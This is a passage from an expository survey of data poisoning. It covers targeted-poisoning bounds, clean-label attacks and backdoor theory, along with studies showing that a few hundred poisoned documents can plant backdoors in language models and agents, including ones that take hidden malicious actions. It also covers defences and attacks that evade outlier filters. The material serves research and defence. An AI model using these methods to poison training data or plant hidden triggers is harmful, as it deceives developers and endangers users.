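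- With probability one half, the bias is one of nine values from 42 to 58 per cent, 2 points apart. The adversary then shifts the data by 1 point in the direction that misleads the learner.
- Otherwise the bias is 41 or 59 per cent, and the adversary leaves the data alone.

A learner loses accuracy at the nine middle values if its prediction changes between 41 and 59 per cent, because the adversary exploits the change, and at the two outer values if its prediction hardly changes. With a large sample, any learner's average excess error is at least about 2.8 points.

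Lower bounds in learning theory often use a different distribution for each sample size, which leaves open whether the error on any one distribution eventually falls. Here the same finite set of distributions proves the bound for every sample size, so for any learner, at least one distribution in the set gives an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes.

### Why deterministic learners fail

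Changing a small fraction of the sample is usually enough to flip its majority vote. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads has a standard deviation of 500, so it almost always lies within 1,500 of half a million. An adversary who can change about 1,500 tosses, or 0.15 per cent, can nearly always make the majority differ from the test toss. A learner that predicts the majority then has an error close to 1, although always guessing the same side would be wrong only half the time.

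*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that every deterministic learner has this weakness. The probability that such a learner predicts heads is a polynomial in the coin's bias p, so it is continuous. It must be 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1, or the learner would always be wrong about a coin that only lands on one side. The adversary chooses a bias in between at which the probability is exactly one half. A theorem by Michel Talagrand then implies that almost every sample is within a few times √n changes of one that leads to the opposite prediction. An adversary who can change 3√n tosses fails less than once in 4,000 attempts. For a million tosses, 3√n is 0.3 per cent of the data, and this share shrinks as the sample grows.

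Earlier work used the same kind of argument when all labels are correct. Suppose a learner has a small but not negligible chance of misclassifying a particular input, depending on which training sample is drawn. According to Blum and colleagues, an adversary can raise that chance to nearly 1 by replacing √n training examples, up to logarithmic factors, with other correctly labelled ones. These results concern individual inputs and do not show how many are vulnerable, so they are consistent with an overall error of order dη.

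Deterministic learners can still be useful when some rule in the class is nearly perfect. If the best rule has risk L, the block-voting method, with a different algorithm on each block, has error at most a constant times L plus a term of order dη. No deterministic learner can achieve a constant below 2. This bound may be acceptable when L is 0.1 per cent, but it is too weak to be useful when L is near one half.

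### Sampling a hypothesis by its training error

The error under attack is at most the error on clean data plus the probability that the adversary can change the prediction. A learner needs both to be small, since one that labels every email "legitimate" never changes its predictions but misses all spam.

Taking the majority of a small random sample achieves this balance for one coin. For richer classes, however, a few changes to a small sample can have a large effect on what a standard learner returns. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* uses the full sample instead and makes the choice of hypothesis random. In a finite class H, the learner picks h with probability proportional to

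e^(−sT(h)), where s = √(ln|H|/η)

and T(h) is the training error. With 1,000 hypotheses and η at 0.001, s is about 83. A hypothesis with 1 point more training error than another is then less than half as likely, and one with 10 points more is about 4,000 times less likely.

1. Replacing 0.1 per cent of the examples changes each T(h) by at most 0.001. This changes the probability of any hypothesis by a factor of at most e^(2sη), or about 1.18.
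2. If the learner would have misclassified x with probability 50 per cent, the adversary can raise that to at most 59 per cent.
3. The average training error of the chosen hypothesis exceeds the lowest available by at most ln|H|/s, or 8.3 points.

A larger s would reduce the third figure but give the adversary more influence. The value above balances the two, making both of order √(η ln|H|).

For an infinite class, the learner also draws a random subsample of about √(d/η) examples and keeps one hypothesis for each way the class can label them. With d at 10, the subsample has about 100 examples and at most about a 10 per cent chance of containing a corrupted one. A class of VC dimension 10 can label 100 points in at most about 2 × 10¹⁴ ways. The logarithm of this number is only 33, so the excess error depends on d rather than on the size of the class.

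This sampling rule comes from research on differential privacy, where it is called the exponential mechanism. A differentially private method must produce nearly the same distribution of results if one person's record changes, so that the results reveal little about anyone. Resistance to poisoning also requires that a few examples have little effect on the output. In a sample of 100,000, changing one example alters the probability of any hypothesis by a factor of at most e^0.0017. Group privacy extends the guarantee to several records by multiplying these factors, so the limit for 100 records is e^0.17, the factor of 1.18 in step 1. The guarantee weakens as the group grows, so it gives little protection against an adversary who controls a large share of the data.

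### An adversary who sees the random bits

An adversary might discover the learner's random numbers, for instance because the software uses a predictable seed. If the learner takes the majority of 101 randomly chosen tosses, the adversary can then see which tosses it will use and change just enough of them to reverse the result.

A randomised learner can be less vulnerable than a deterministic one even when the adversary sees its random numbers. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* shows how to convert any randomised learner into one that does equally well when the adversary sees its random numbers. The new learner calculates the probability q that the original would label x as spam, draws a single number r between 0 and 1, and labels x as spam if r is at most q.

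Suppose that x is spam and that the adversary can lower q from 0.8 to 0.7. Its best move is to do so whether or not it can see r, and this causes an error only when r is above 0.7, which happens with probability 0.3. An adversary that sees r knows whether the attack will work, but cannot make it work more often.

The attack on deterministic learners fails here because the adversary chooses the distribution before the learner draws r. That attack requires the adversary to know the learner's exact behaviour when it chooses the coin's bias, so that it can choose the bias at which the learner is undecided.

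### Correct examples that cause a chosen error

Blum and colleagues study an adversary that knows the test point and can add any number of correctly labelled training examples, but cannot change the data in any other way. They assume the realisable setting and call a test point attackable if some set of additions makes the learner misclassify it. ERM's average error stays low under such additions, but nearly every test point may still be attackable.

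Suppose that a rule labels one interval between 0 and 1 positive and everything else negative, and that the true interval is empty, so every label is negative. One version of ERM returns the longest interval that contains no negative example. The adversary adds negative examples to the gaps longer than the one containing the test point x, until the gap containing x is the longest. The learner then labels x positive. With 1,000 training examples, the wrong interval typically covers only about 0.2 per cent of inputs, but the adversary can do this for any x that is not a training example. Another version of ERM returns the shortest interval that contains all the positive examples. Adding correctly labelled examples can never make this version mislabel a point that it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

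The shortest-interval method is a case of the Closure algorithm, which labels an input positive only if every hypothesis that fits the data does. Additional correct examples can only rule out hypotheses, so the positive region never shrinks, and it always stays within the true one. The algorithm learns well if the hypothesis class is closed under intersection, meaning that for any two hypotheses, the class also contains the one that labels an input positive exactly when both do. Axis-aligned rectangles have this property. The table gives the number of examples that suffice, with probability 1 − δ, for at most a fraction ε of test points to be attackable.

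| Class | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|
| Any class with d = 1 | 2 ln(1/δ)/ε |
| Classes closed under intersection | (21d + 16 ln(3/δ))/ε |
| Unions of up to k intervals | Order (k log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε |
| Linear rules in two or more dimensions | No number is enough |

For rectangles in the plane, with ε and δ at 1 per cent, the second row gives about 17,500 examples.

The failure of linear rules has a geometric proof. Suppose inputs lie on the surface of a ball and the true boundary cuts off a cap. The genuine examples are all positive and lie on the edge of the cap, which is a circle. To attack a point x on this circle, the adversary takes a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at x, and adds random points from it, correctly labelled negative. The training data then contain points from two touching circles with opposite labels, and the learner cannot determine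 which circle is genuine. If the second were genuine, x would be negative. Any learner is therefore wrong about x half the time, however many genuine examples it has.

Linear rules become learnable if the genuine data keep a minimum distance from the boundary, called a margin, but the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the dimension. The support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the examples of both classes, can fail after the adversary adds a single example. In high dimensions, random examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, so few of them are close to the test point x. A correctly labelled example from the other class, placed just across the true boundary from x, then makes the machine assign x to that class. Blum and colleagues construct data with a margin of 1/8 for which keeping the attackable share below 1 per cent would take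 at least about 3.4 billion examples in 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. The support vector machine learns linear rules at the best possible rate on clean data, so efficient learning does not guarantee resistance to these attacks. However, if a deterministic learner's attackable share goes to zero as the sample grows, whatever the target and distribution, its error on clean data falls at the best possible rate, 1/n.

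Later work has measured how correct additions affect average error when the adversary sees the training sample but not the test point. Larsen and colleagues prove that n additions to n clean examples can force the one-inclusion graph algorithm to an average error of 25 per cent, even for a class of VC dimension 1. ERM does much better. According to *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?*, Mehrotra proved in 2026 that the best guarantee for all classes of a given VC dimension d ≥ 2 is of order (d/n) log(n/d), which ERM achieves and which is only a logarithmic factor above the clean rate. The same paper shows that correct additions do not increase a learner's average error if they can only shrink the set of inputs it gets wrong, as with Closure. The VC dimension does not determine which classes have an accurate learner of this kind. For example, one class of VC dimension 2 keeps the clean rate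 of 1/n, while another has a rate of log(n)/n.

Limiting the number of additions makes every class of finite VC dimension d learnable again, even against a targeted adversary. If the adversary can add at most t examples, the learner splits its data into 10t + 1 random blocks, runs ERM on each and takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong only if at least 5t + 1 hypotheses are wrong, and the additions can reach only t blocks, so at least 4t + 1 of the wrong hypotheses come from clean blocks. This method keeps the share of attackable test points below ε with about dt/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, and some classes need that many. If d is 10 and ε is 1 per cent, each example that the adversary can add requires about 1,000 more genuine ones.

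If the adversary's additions are a fixed share η of the sample, so that t = ηn, then n = dt/ε gives ε = dη, the same rate as for an adversary who can replace examples with anything. So for the hardest classes, checking that every training label is correct does not lower the rate at which a targeted adversary can cause errors.

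## Backdoors and the number of poisoned examples they need

An adversary plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data so that the model learns to react to a trigger, such as a rare character or phrase. The adversary can later add the trigger to any input, so unlike a targeted adversary, it does not need to know the test input before training starts. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger.

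*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) uses a spam filter as its example. The attacker adds a watermark that readers would not notice to ordinary spam, then gets these emails into the training set labelled "legitimate". The trained filter passes spam that carries the watermark and blocks other spam. The paper defines a trigger as a function patch that alters an input x without changing its correct label, so watermarked spam is still spam. The attack succeeds if the filter has low risk on clean email and also labels patch(x) "legitimate" for at least a fraction 1 − ε of new spam emails x.

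Developers usually check a model on held-out data, which are clean examples they did not use for training. This estimates the model's risk, to which triggered inputs contribute almost nothing because they almost never occur. If one genuine email in a million contains the watermark by chance, the backdoor adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to the error rate, and a held-out set of 10,000 emails has only a 1 per cent chance of containing any triggered emails. Training error does not reveal the backdoor either, because the model also fits the poisoned examples. Adversarial risk would reveal it, but only if the developer included the trigger among the changes to test.

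### Excess capacity

A backdoor needs a hypothesis class containing a rule that gives the right labels on clean data and the attacker's labels on triggered inputs. Manoj and Blum measure a class's ability to fit such extra labels by its memorisation capacity. This is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs such that, however we assign a label to each set, some rule in the class produces those labels and still agrees with the true rule on clean data with probability 1. The capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension d, because one point from each set gives k points that the class can label in every possible way.

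Three examples show how much the capacity can vary:

- A linear filter has a weight for each of 10,000 words, but its users' mail contains only 9,000 of them. The other 1,000 weights have no effect on clean mail, so the capacity is at least 1,000.
- A rule on the interval from 0 to 1 may switch labels up to ten times, and the true rule switches four times. A spike at a single point uses two switches, so there is room for at least three spikes.
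- A linear rule must pass through the origin, and the clean data fill a convex region around it. Any change to the boundary mislabels some clean inputs, so the capacity is zero.

Manoj and Blum prove that an attacker in their setting can plant a backdoor exactly when the capacity, counting only sets that the available triggers can reach, is at least one. If the capacity is k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once. In a linear model with far more weights than the clean data use, a random direction works as a trigger with high probability, even if the attacker knows nothing about the data.

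They also prove that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not depend on the number of clean ones. Spare capacity guarantees that some rule fits both the clean and the poisoned examples, so ERM returns a rule with no training errors. The poisoned examples are independent draws of triggered spam, all labelled "legitimate". These examples eliminate every rule that still blocks more than a share ε of triggered spam, just as clean examples eliminate bad hypotheses in ordinary learning. The attacker therefore needs on the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε poisoned examples, the usual sample size for the realisable setting.

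For a class of a million hypotheses, about 370 poisoned emails are enough for a 99 per cent chance of a backdoor that works on 95 per cent of spam. They would make up 3.6 per cent of a training set with 10,000 clean emails, and 0.00004 per cent of one with a billion.

The number of poisoned examples needed does not depend on the clean sample size because the clean examples do not counteract the poisoned ones. Suppose a filter classifies emails that contain the trigger by a majority vote among the training emails that also contain it. If genuine mail never contains the trigger, a hundred planted emails decide the vote whether the rest of the sample holds a thousand emails or a billion. If one genuine email in a million contains it, a billion clean emails supply 1,000 opposing votes, and the attacker needs more than 1,000 planted emails.

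The theorem also assumes a learner that fits every example exactly. In the kernel regression discussed earlier, the penalty acts like nλ opposing votes, so at a fixed λ the attacker needs more poisoned examples as n grows. Manoj and Blum show that a linear learner required to have a wide margin cannot fit the training set once it contains enough poisoned examples with small triggers. The number of poisoned examples in their result grows with d, so the theory does not settle whether larger models need more of them.

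### 250 documents

Language models learn from text on the public web, where an attacker may be able to publish or edit pages. Earlier experiments usually let the attacker control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an enormous number of pages for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents or their number. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard estimate of the best use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They trained each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents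 placed at random in the text, and ran each version three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuation. Random text has very high perplexity, and a rise above 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

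No attack with 100 documents succeeded. With 250 or 500 documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives the following shares.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
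| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in models of different sizes, most clearly in the runs with 500. Larger models were trained on more clean text, which could weaken the backdoor, but they also learn from fewer examples, which could strengthen it, so the two effects may have cancelled out. Extra runs at the two smallest sizes partly separate these effects by varying the amount of clean text by a factor of four while keeping the model size fixed. The attack worked about equally well across these runs.

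To test other conditions with less computation, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from saved checkpoints. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the training examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The stage of training made little difference. Four batches of only poisoned examples were enough, whether they were inserted after about a quarter, half or nearly all of the original training.

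The attack needed more poisoned examples when they made up half of a batch instead of a tenth. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack requires a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. A model updates its parameters once per batch, so 250 documents provide more of these updates when scattered across many batches than when concentrated in a few.

The backdoored Pythia model scored within 1 percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too. Further training on clean text quickly stopped this but weakened the backdoor only slowly, so for a time the backdoor became harder to discover. In one run, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps. How fast it fell depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread over the batches,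 but Souly and colleagues compared too few arrangements to find a rule.

They found that success also depended on the number of poisoned examples in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, for both this backdoor and the switch to German.

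None of this conflicts with the bounds on average error. In the model with 13 billion parameters, about one training token in 620,000 was poisoned. At that rate, the bound of 2η allows an error of about three in a million on clean data, and a backdoor that doesn't change the model's behaviour on ordinary text causes almost no such error. The overall share of poisoned data is a poor measure of the attacker's influence, because the poisoned share of the training documents that contain the trigger is close to 100 per cent at every model size. The rate for targeted attacks, dη, gives no useful limit for a model with a very large d.

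### Behaviours that take more examples

Souly and colleagues measured simple behaviours, such as gibberish and a change of language, before the post-training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a further test, post-training removed the backdoors they had inserted during pretraining.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a harder goal, which was to make an agent that operates a computer through typed commands issue a command of the attacker's choice when a trigger appeared. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then put each model through three stages of clean post-training. The table gives the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

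| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Success after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 250 | 0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 20.0% |

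The run in the fifth row used a different type of trigger from the others. Each row is a single run, which probably explains why 2,500 documents worked slightly better than 50,000 in the largest model. The 50,000 documents worked much better in the model with 1.7 billion parameters than in the one with 4 billion, which trained on 2.5 times as much text. We would not expect this difference if a backdoor needed a constant number of poisoned documents. But repeated runs with the same settings also differed widely, so the comparison is weak evidence against a constant number.

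Model size had a clearer effect when Hu and colleagues trained all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. With the more effective of their two trigger types, the attack's average success rate was 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. After pretraining, the poisoned models' benchmark scores on clean inputs were within 1 point of an unpoisoned model's.

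The content of the poisoned examples can matter as much as their number. In the largest model, one way of writing the documents gave the 92.7 per cent above, and another gave 3.2 per cent with the same trigger and amount of poisoned text. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports a similar spread in fine-tuning. Success ranged from 3 to 80 per cent depending on which examples were poisoned, with the model, clean data, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples held fixed. Tests that choose these examples at random can therefore greatly underestimate how often a careful attacker would succeed.

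In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to add a hidden malicious action to its normal work when a trigger appeared, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90 per cent of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when these made up nearly half of the training set. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The installation rate showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the training set.

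Near this threshold, the backdoor's success depended on chance. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but the backdoor worked on 23 per cent of triggered requests in one run and 99.7 per cent in another, a difference that a developer could not have detected from the loss alone.

### When clean data help the attacker

Clean examples can make a backdoor more selective. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, 36 models learned the backdoor from training sets in which poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, and 31 of them took the malicious action on at most 2 per cent of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. The other 20 had learned the action but took it more often without the trigger, which makes such models much easier to catch.

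Adding clean examples can even create a backdoor that the poisoned ones cannot produce alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that such data can pass a trait on to another copy of the same model. Every prompt for these lists mentioned the name Michael. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 of the lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written without the instruction, from prompts that did not mention Michael. A model fine-tuned on the combined set answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the combined set still had no effect.

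With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the attack's success rate peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the data were poisoned and fell to zero when all the data were poisoned. The attack needed at least about 500 poisoned examples alongside 100,000 clean ones.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression on two features, one for the task (continuing a list) and one for the trigger (the name). In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so the learner cannot tell which of them causes the trait. The penalty favours the task feature, which is larger and therefore needs a smaller weight. But ordinary conversation does not involve lists of numbers, so the trait does not appear there. Clean lists show that the task occurs without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. With m poisoned and n₀ clean examples, the model shows a fraction

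L = 1 / (1 + b/m + b/(a + qn₀))

of the trait when it meets the trigger in conversation. Here a and b express the strength of the penalty on the task and trigger features as numbers of examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and b = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76 per cent.

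As the clean data grow, L approaches m/(m + b), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This may be one reason the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant. The explanation holds only if the penalty's total weight is fixed. If the penalty grew in proportion to the sample size, as it does in the kernel regression with a fixed λ, the attacker would need more poisoned examples too.

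The same effect occurred in a small image classifier, so it is not specific to language models. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 training images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. When they added the patch to test images of other digits, the classifier labelled 9.8 per cent of them as 7. This rose to 60.5 per cent after they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data. Adding the same number of clean images of other digits instead lowered the rate to 6.2 per cent, so the clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones to produce the effect.

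The regression model does not cover every result. A second language model learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. Once the poisoned share was so low that the average batch held less than one poisoned example, more clean data began to weaken the backdoor. That limit does not seem to apply to pretraining, since the backdoor still formed in Souly and colleagues' largest model, which was trained on one poisoned document per billion tokens. Clean data have also blocked some attacks. Clarke and colleagues cite work on preference data (records of which answers people prefer) in which poisoning less than about 5 per cent of the data failed to produce a backdoor that worked on all requests.

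### Trigger strength

An attacker can make up for a small number of poisoned examples with a stronger trigger, such as a brighter watermark, although people are then more likely to notice it. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calls this trade-off the budget curve. The curve gives the weakest trigger that reaches a chosen success rate for each share of training examples poisoned.

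They calculate the curve for two equally common classes of inputs, which form normally distributed clouds around μ and −μ. The attacker takes some examples of the first class, moves them a distance α in a direction v and gives them the label of the second class. The learner fits

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

by least squares and predicts the class from the sign of f(x). With β fixed at zero, this is a linear classifier. It stands for networks whose internal features stay the same during training. With β free and u aligned with the trigger, it stands for networks that learn new features, as most modern networks do. The trigger in the following calculation is unrelated to the difference between the classes.

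1. In the linear model, the poisoned examples tilt w against the direction v by an amount proportional to ηα.
2. A triggered test input lies a distance α further along v, so the tilt changes its score by an amount proportional to ηα².
3. In the model with a learned feature, least squares also makes β negative, with a size proportional to ηα². The squared feature is about α² on a triggered input, so the score changes by an amount proportional to ηα⁴.

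To keep the success rate constant as η falls, the attacker has to keep ηα² constant in the linear case and ηα⁴ constant with feature learning. The required trigger strength α therefore grows as η^(−1/2) in the linear case and as η^(−1/4) with feature learning. The table applies the formulas for small η to a classifier that is right on 93 per cent of clean inputs and an attacker who wants a 90 per cent success rate. It gives the trigger's strength in standard deviations of the clean data along v.

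| Poisoned share of the sample (η) | Without feature learning | With feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 5 |
| 0.01% | 177 | 16 |
| 0.0001% | 1,770 | 50 |

In both cases, clean accuracy falls only in proportion to η² when η is small, so the attack hardly shows in ordinary tests. The attack's success rate also has the same ceiling, 98.5 per cent here, but the model with a learned feature reaches it with a weaker trigger.

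Seddik and Seddik also trained neural networks on simulated data and three sets of images, and the networks that learned features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoned share tested. They checked the exponents less directly, by measuring the means and covariances of the image classes, drawing 10,000 normally distributed points with those values, and training the simple model on the points instead of the images. The exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4. The poisoned shares were at least half a per cent of the sample, thousands of times higher than the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model.

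Seddik and Seddik present their result as a possible explanation of the near-constant count, but the explanation is only partial. If the number of poisoned examples m is fixed, their share is η = m/n, and the required trigger strength still grows as n^(1/4). Between the 12 billion tokens of Souly and colleagues' smallest standard run and the 260 billion of their largest, the trigger would have to become 2.2 times as strong, or 4.7 times without feature learning. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen the trigger for larger models. With a fixed trigger, the theory requires a fixed share η, with or without feature learning, so if 250 documents were just enough for the smallest model, the largest would need about 5,400. Larger models might react more strongly to the same phrase and so offset the smaller share, but a theory of a single neuron cannot show whether they do.

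Another part of the formula fits the experiments better. The required strength is inversely proportional to

T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where Σ is the covariance of the clean data within each class. T is large when clean inputs hardly vary in the trigger's direction. (Seddik and Seddik describe this the other way round in words, but it follows from their definition.) Their image-based tests put the trigger in the direction of greatest variation, where a trigger detector also disturbs the scores of clean inputs and least squares keeps it weak. A phrase that never occurs in clean text is the opposite case. As the variation along v shrinks to zero, T grows without limit and the required strength falls to zero at any fixed poisoned share, even for the linear model. The trigger then lies in a direction that clean data do not use, which is the spare capacity in Manoj and Blum's theorem.

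### Why overall quality depends on the share

Clean data counteract poison that is not tied to a trigger, so the damage depends on the poisoned share, η. Halder and colleagues found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text follows a power law, Cηᵃ, with a fractional exponent. If a were 4/3, reducing the poisoned share from 1 per cent to 0.00016 per cent would divide the rise by about 115,000. At that lower share, 250 documents were still enough to plant a working backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. However, Halder and colleagues measured the law at much higher shares and caution that it may not hold at very small ones.

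A model with one parameter θ shows why we would expect a = 2. Suppose the loss is θ²/2 on clean data and (θ − 1)²/2 on poisoned data. The learner minimises the mixture

(1 − η)θ²/2 + η(θ − 1)²/2

and settles at θ = η. Its loss on clean data is then η²/2, so half as much poison does a quarter of the damage. With many parameters, the shift is −ηH⁻¹g to first order, where H is the curvature of the clean loss at its minimum and g is the difference between the gradients of the poisoned and clean losses there. The clean loss again rises in proportion to η².

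Halder and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the losses are smooth enough to write as power series and the clean minimum curves upwards in every direction. Only whole-number powers of η can then appear. If training stops before reaching the minimum, the clean loss still has a slope, so a term proportional to η can also appear, but a fractional power needs another cause.

In their regression model, described earlier, the cause is clipping at a threshold τ when the data have heavy tails, with a chance of u^(−k) that a value exceeds u. With plenty of data for each parameter, the exponent arises as follows:

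1. Clipping removes the part of the clean average that comes from values above τ. This loss is proportional to τ^(−(k−1)).
2. Poisoned values can be as large as τ, so they shift the average by an amount proportional to ητ.
3. The best threshold balances these two errors. It is of order η^(−1/k), and both errors are then of order η^(1−1/k).
4. The excess error grows with the square of this shift, so it is of order η^(2−2/k).

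At k = 3 the exponent is 4/3. As k grows, extreme values become rarer and the exponent rises back toward 2. The exponent is fractional because the best threshold changes with η. At a fixed threshold, the clean data would lose the same amount of information whatever the share of poisoned examples.

When there are about as many parameters as examples, each parameter depends on only a few examples, and a single poisoned one can shift it by an amount of order τ. This happens to only a share of the parameters proportional to η, so the average squared error from poison is of order ητ² instead of (ητ)². Clipping adds about τ^(−k) to the error in this case, and the best threshold gives an error of order η^(k/(k+2)). At k = 3 the exponent is only 0.6, because each parameter has too few clean examples to dilute the poison.

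Language models are not trained with such a threshold, but Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time has a similar effect. Training quickly adjusts the parameters in directions where the loss curves steeply and leaves the flat directions partly learned. Longer training extracts more information from the flat directions, but a small amount of poison can also move the parameters far in those directions. Their measurements of a 168-million-parameter model suggest that flat directions are common enough to produce a heavy tail. In a larger model, C and a drifted as training continued, which also indicates that training time matters. But the explanation gives a fractional power only for training runs of a certain length, which depends on η, and Halder and colleagues assume their runs were about that long.

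## Defences and what they can guarantee

When an adversary corrupts a share η of the training data, no learner can avoid an error of order η in the worst case. A defence can at best keep a model's error close to that limit. Some defences have worked only against the attacks their designers tried. Others come with a certificate, a proved statement about average error or a single prediction that holds under any corruption within a stated budget.

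### Filtering out suspicious examples

RONI (Reject On Negative Impact), the filter that caught the dictionary emails in the SpamBayes study, judges each new training email by its effect on accuracy. Barreno and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Draw several training sets of 100 messages from the existing mail, each with a quiz set of 100 more.
2. Train the spam filter on each set with and without the new email, and compare its accuracy on the quiz set.
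3. Do the same for 50 ordinary emails to find out how much one email normally changes accuracy.
4. Reject the new email if its effect is more than three standard deviations worse than the median.

When 1 per cent of the roughly 1,000 messages in an inbox came from the Usenet dictionary attack, SpamBayes recognised only 47 per cent of legitimate mail. RONI raised this to 95 per cent. It did much less against the focused attack. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target email, RONI rejected only a quarter of the attack emails, and 66 per cent of the targets still went to the spam folder. RONI also made training about 100 times slower. Because it tests emails one at a time, it can miss attack emails that do noticeable harm only in large numbers. If each of 100 planted emails lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, none of them stands out on a quiz set of 100 messages.

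RONI offers no guarantee against a new attack. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) derives a guarantee for learners that remove outliers and then fit a linear classifier. The filter might accept only points within a certain distance of the centre of their class. The classifier minimises the hinge loss, which is never negative and is at least 1 on every misclassified example. The ratio of poisoned to clean examples is denoted η.

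1. With enough data, the average loss on new examples is close to the average loss on the clean training examples.
2. Losses are never negative, so including the poisoned examples that pass the filter can only raise the total.
3. The learner minimises this total, so it does at least as well on it as any fixed model θ would.

For every θ, the learner's loss on new examples is therefore at most about

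(average clean loss of θ) + η × (largest loss of θ at any point the filter accepts)

If some model has an average clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of at most 2 on any accepted point, 3 per cent of poison cannot push the error above 11 per cent. An algorithm searches for the model that gives the lowest bound, and the worst points it finds during the search form a candidate attack. The bound is approximate because it assumes that the model does not overfit and that the filter removes few important clean examples.

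The results depended heavily on the data. Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class centres. On MNIST-1-7, a set of handwritten 1s and 7s, none of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4 per cent, even with 30 per cent poison, and the certified limit was 7 per cent. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, 3 per cent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* attributes this to the thousands of irrelevant words in the reviews, which give an attacker many ways to build harmful examples that the filter accepts.

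A real defender has to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data, so an attacker can shift those estimates to make the filter accept points it would otherwise reject. With 30 per cent poison, this attack raised the error on MNIST-1-7 to 40 per cent.

Later attacks defeated outlier filters more thoroughly. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to get past five common types of outlier detector. Adding 3 per cent of poisoned data raised the error from 3 to 24 per cent on the Enron spam data and from 12 to 29 per cent on IMDB. The attacks place many poisoned examples at the same few points. This evades the detector that removes examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour, because six identical examples are at distance zero from one another, however far they lie from the rest of the data. Against detectors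 that measure distance from a class centre, the attacks search for the most harmful points within the permitted distance.

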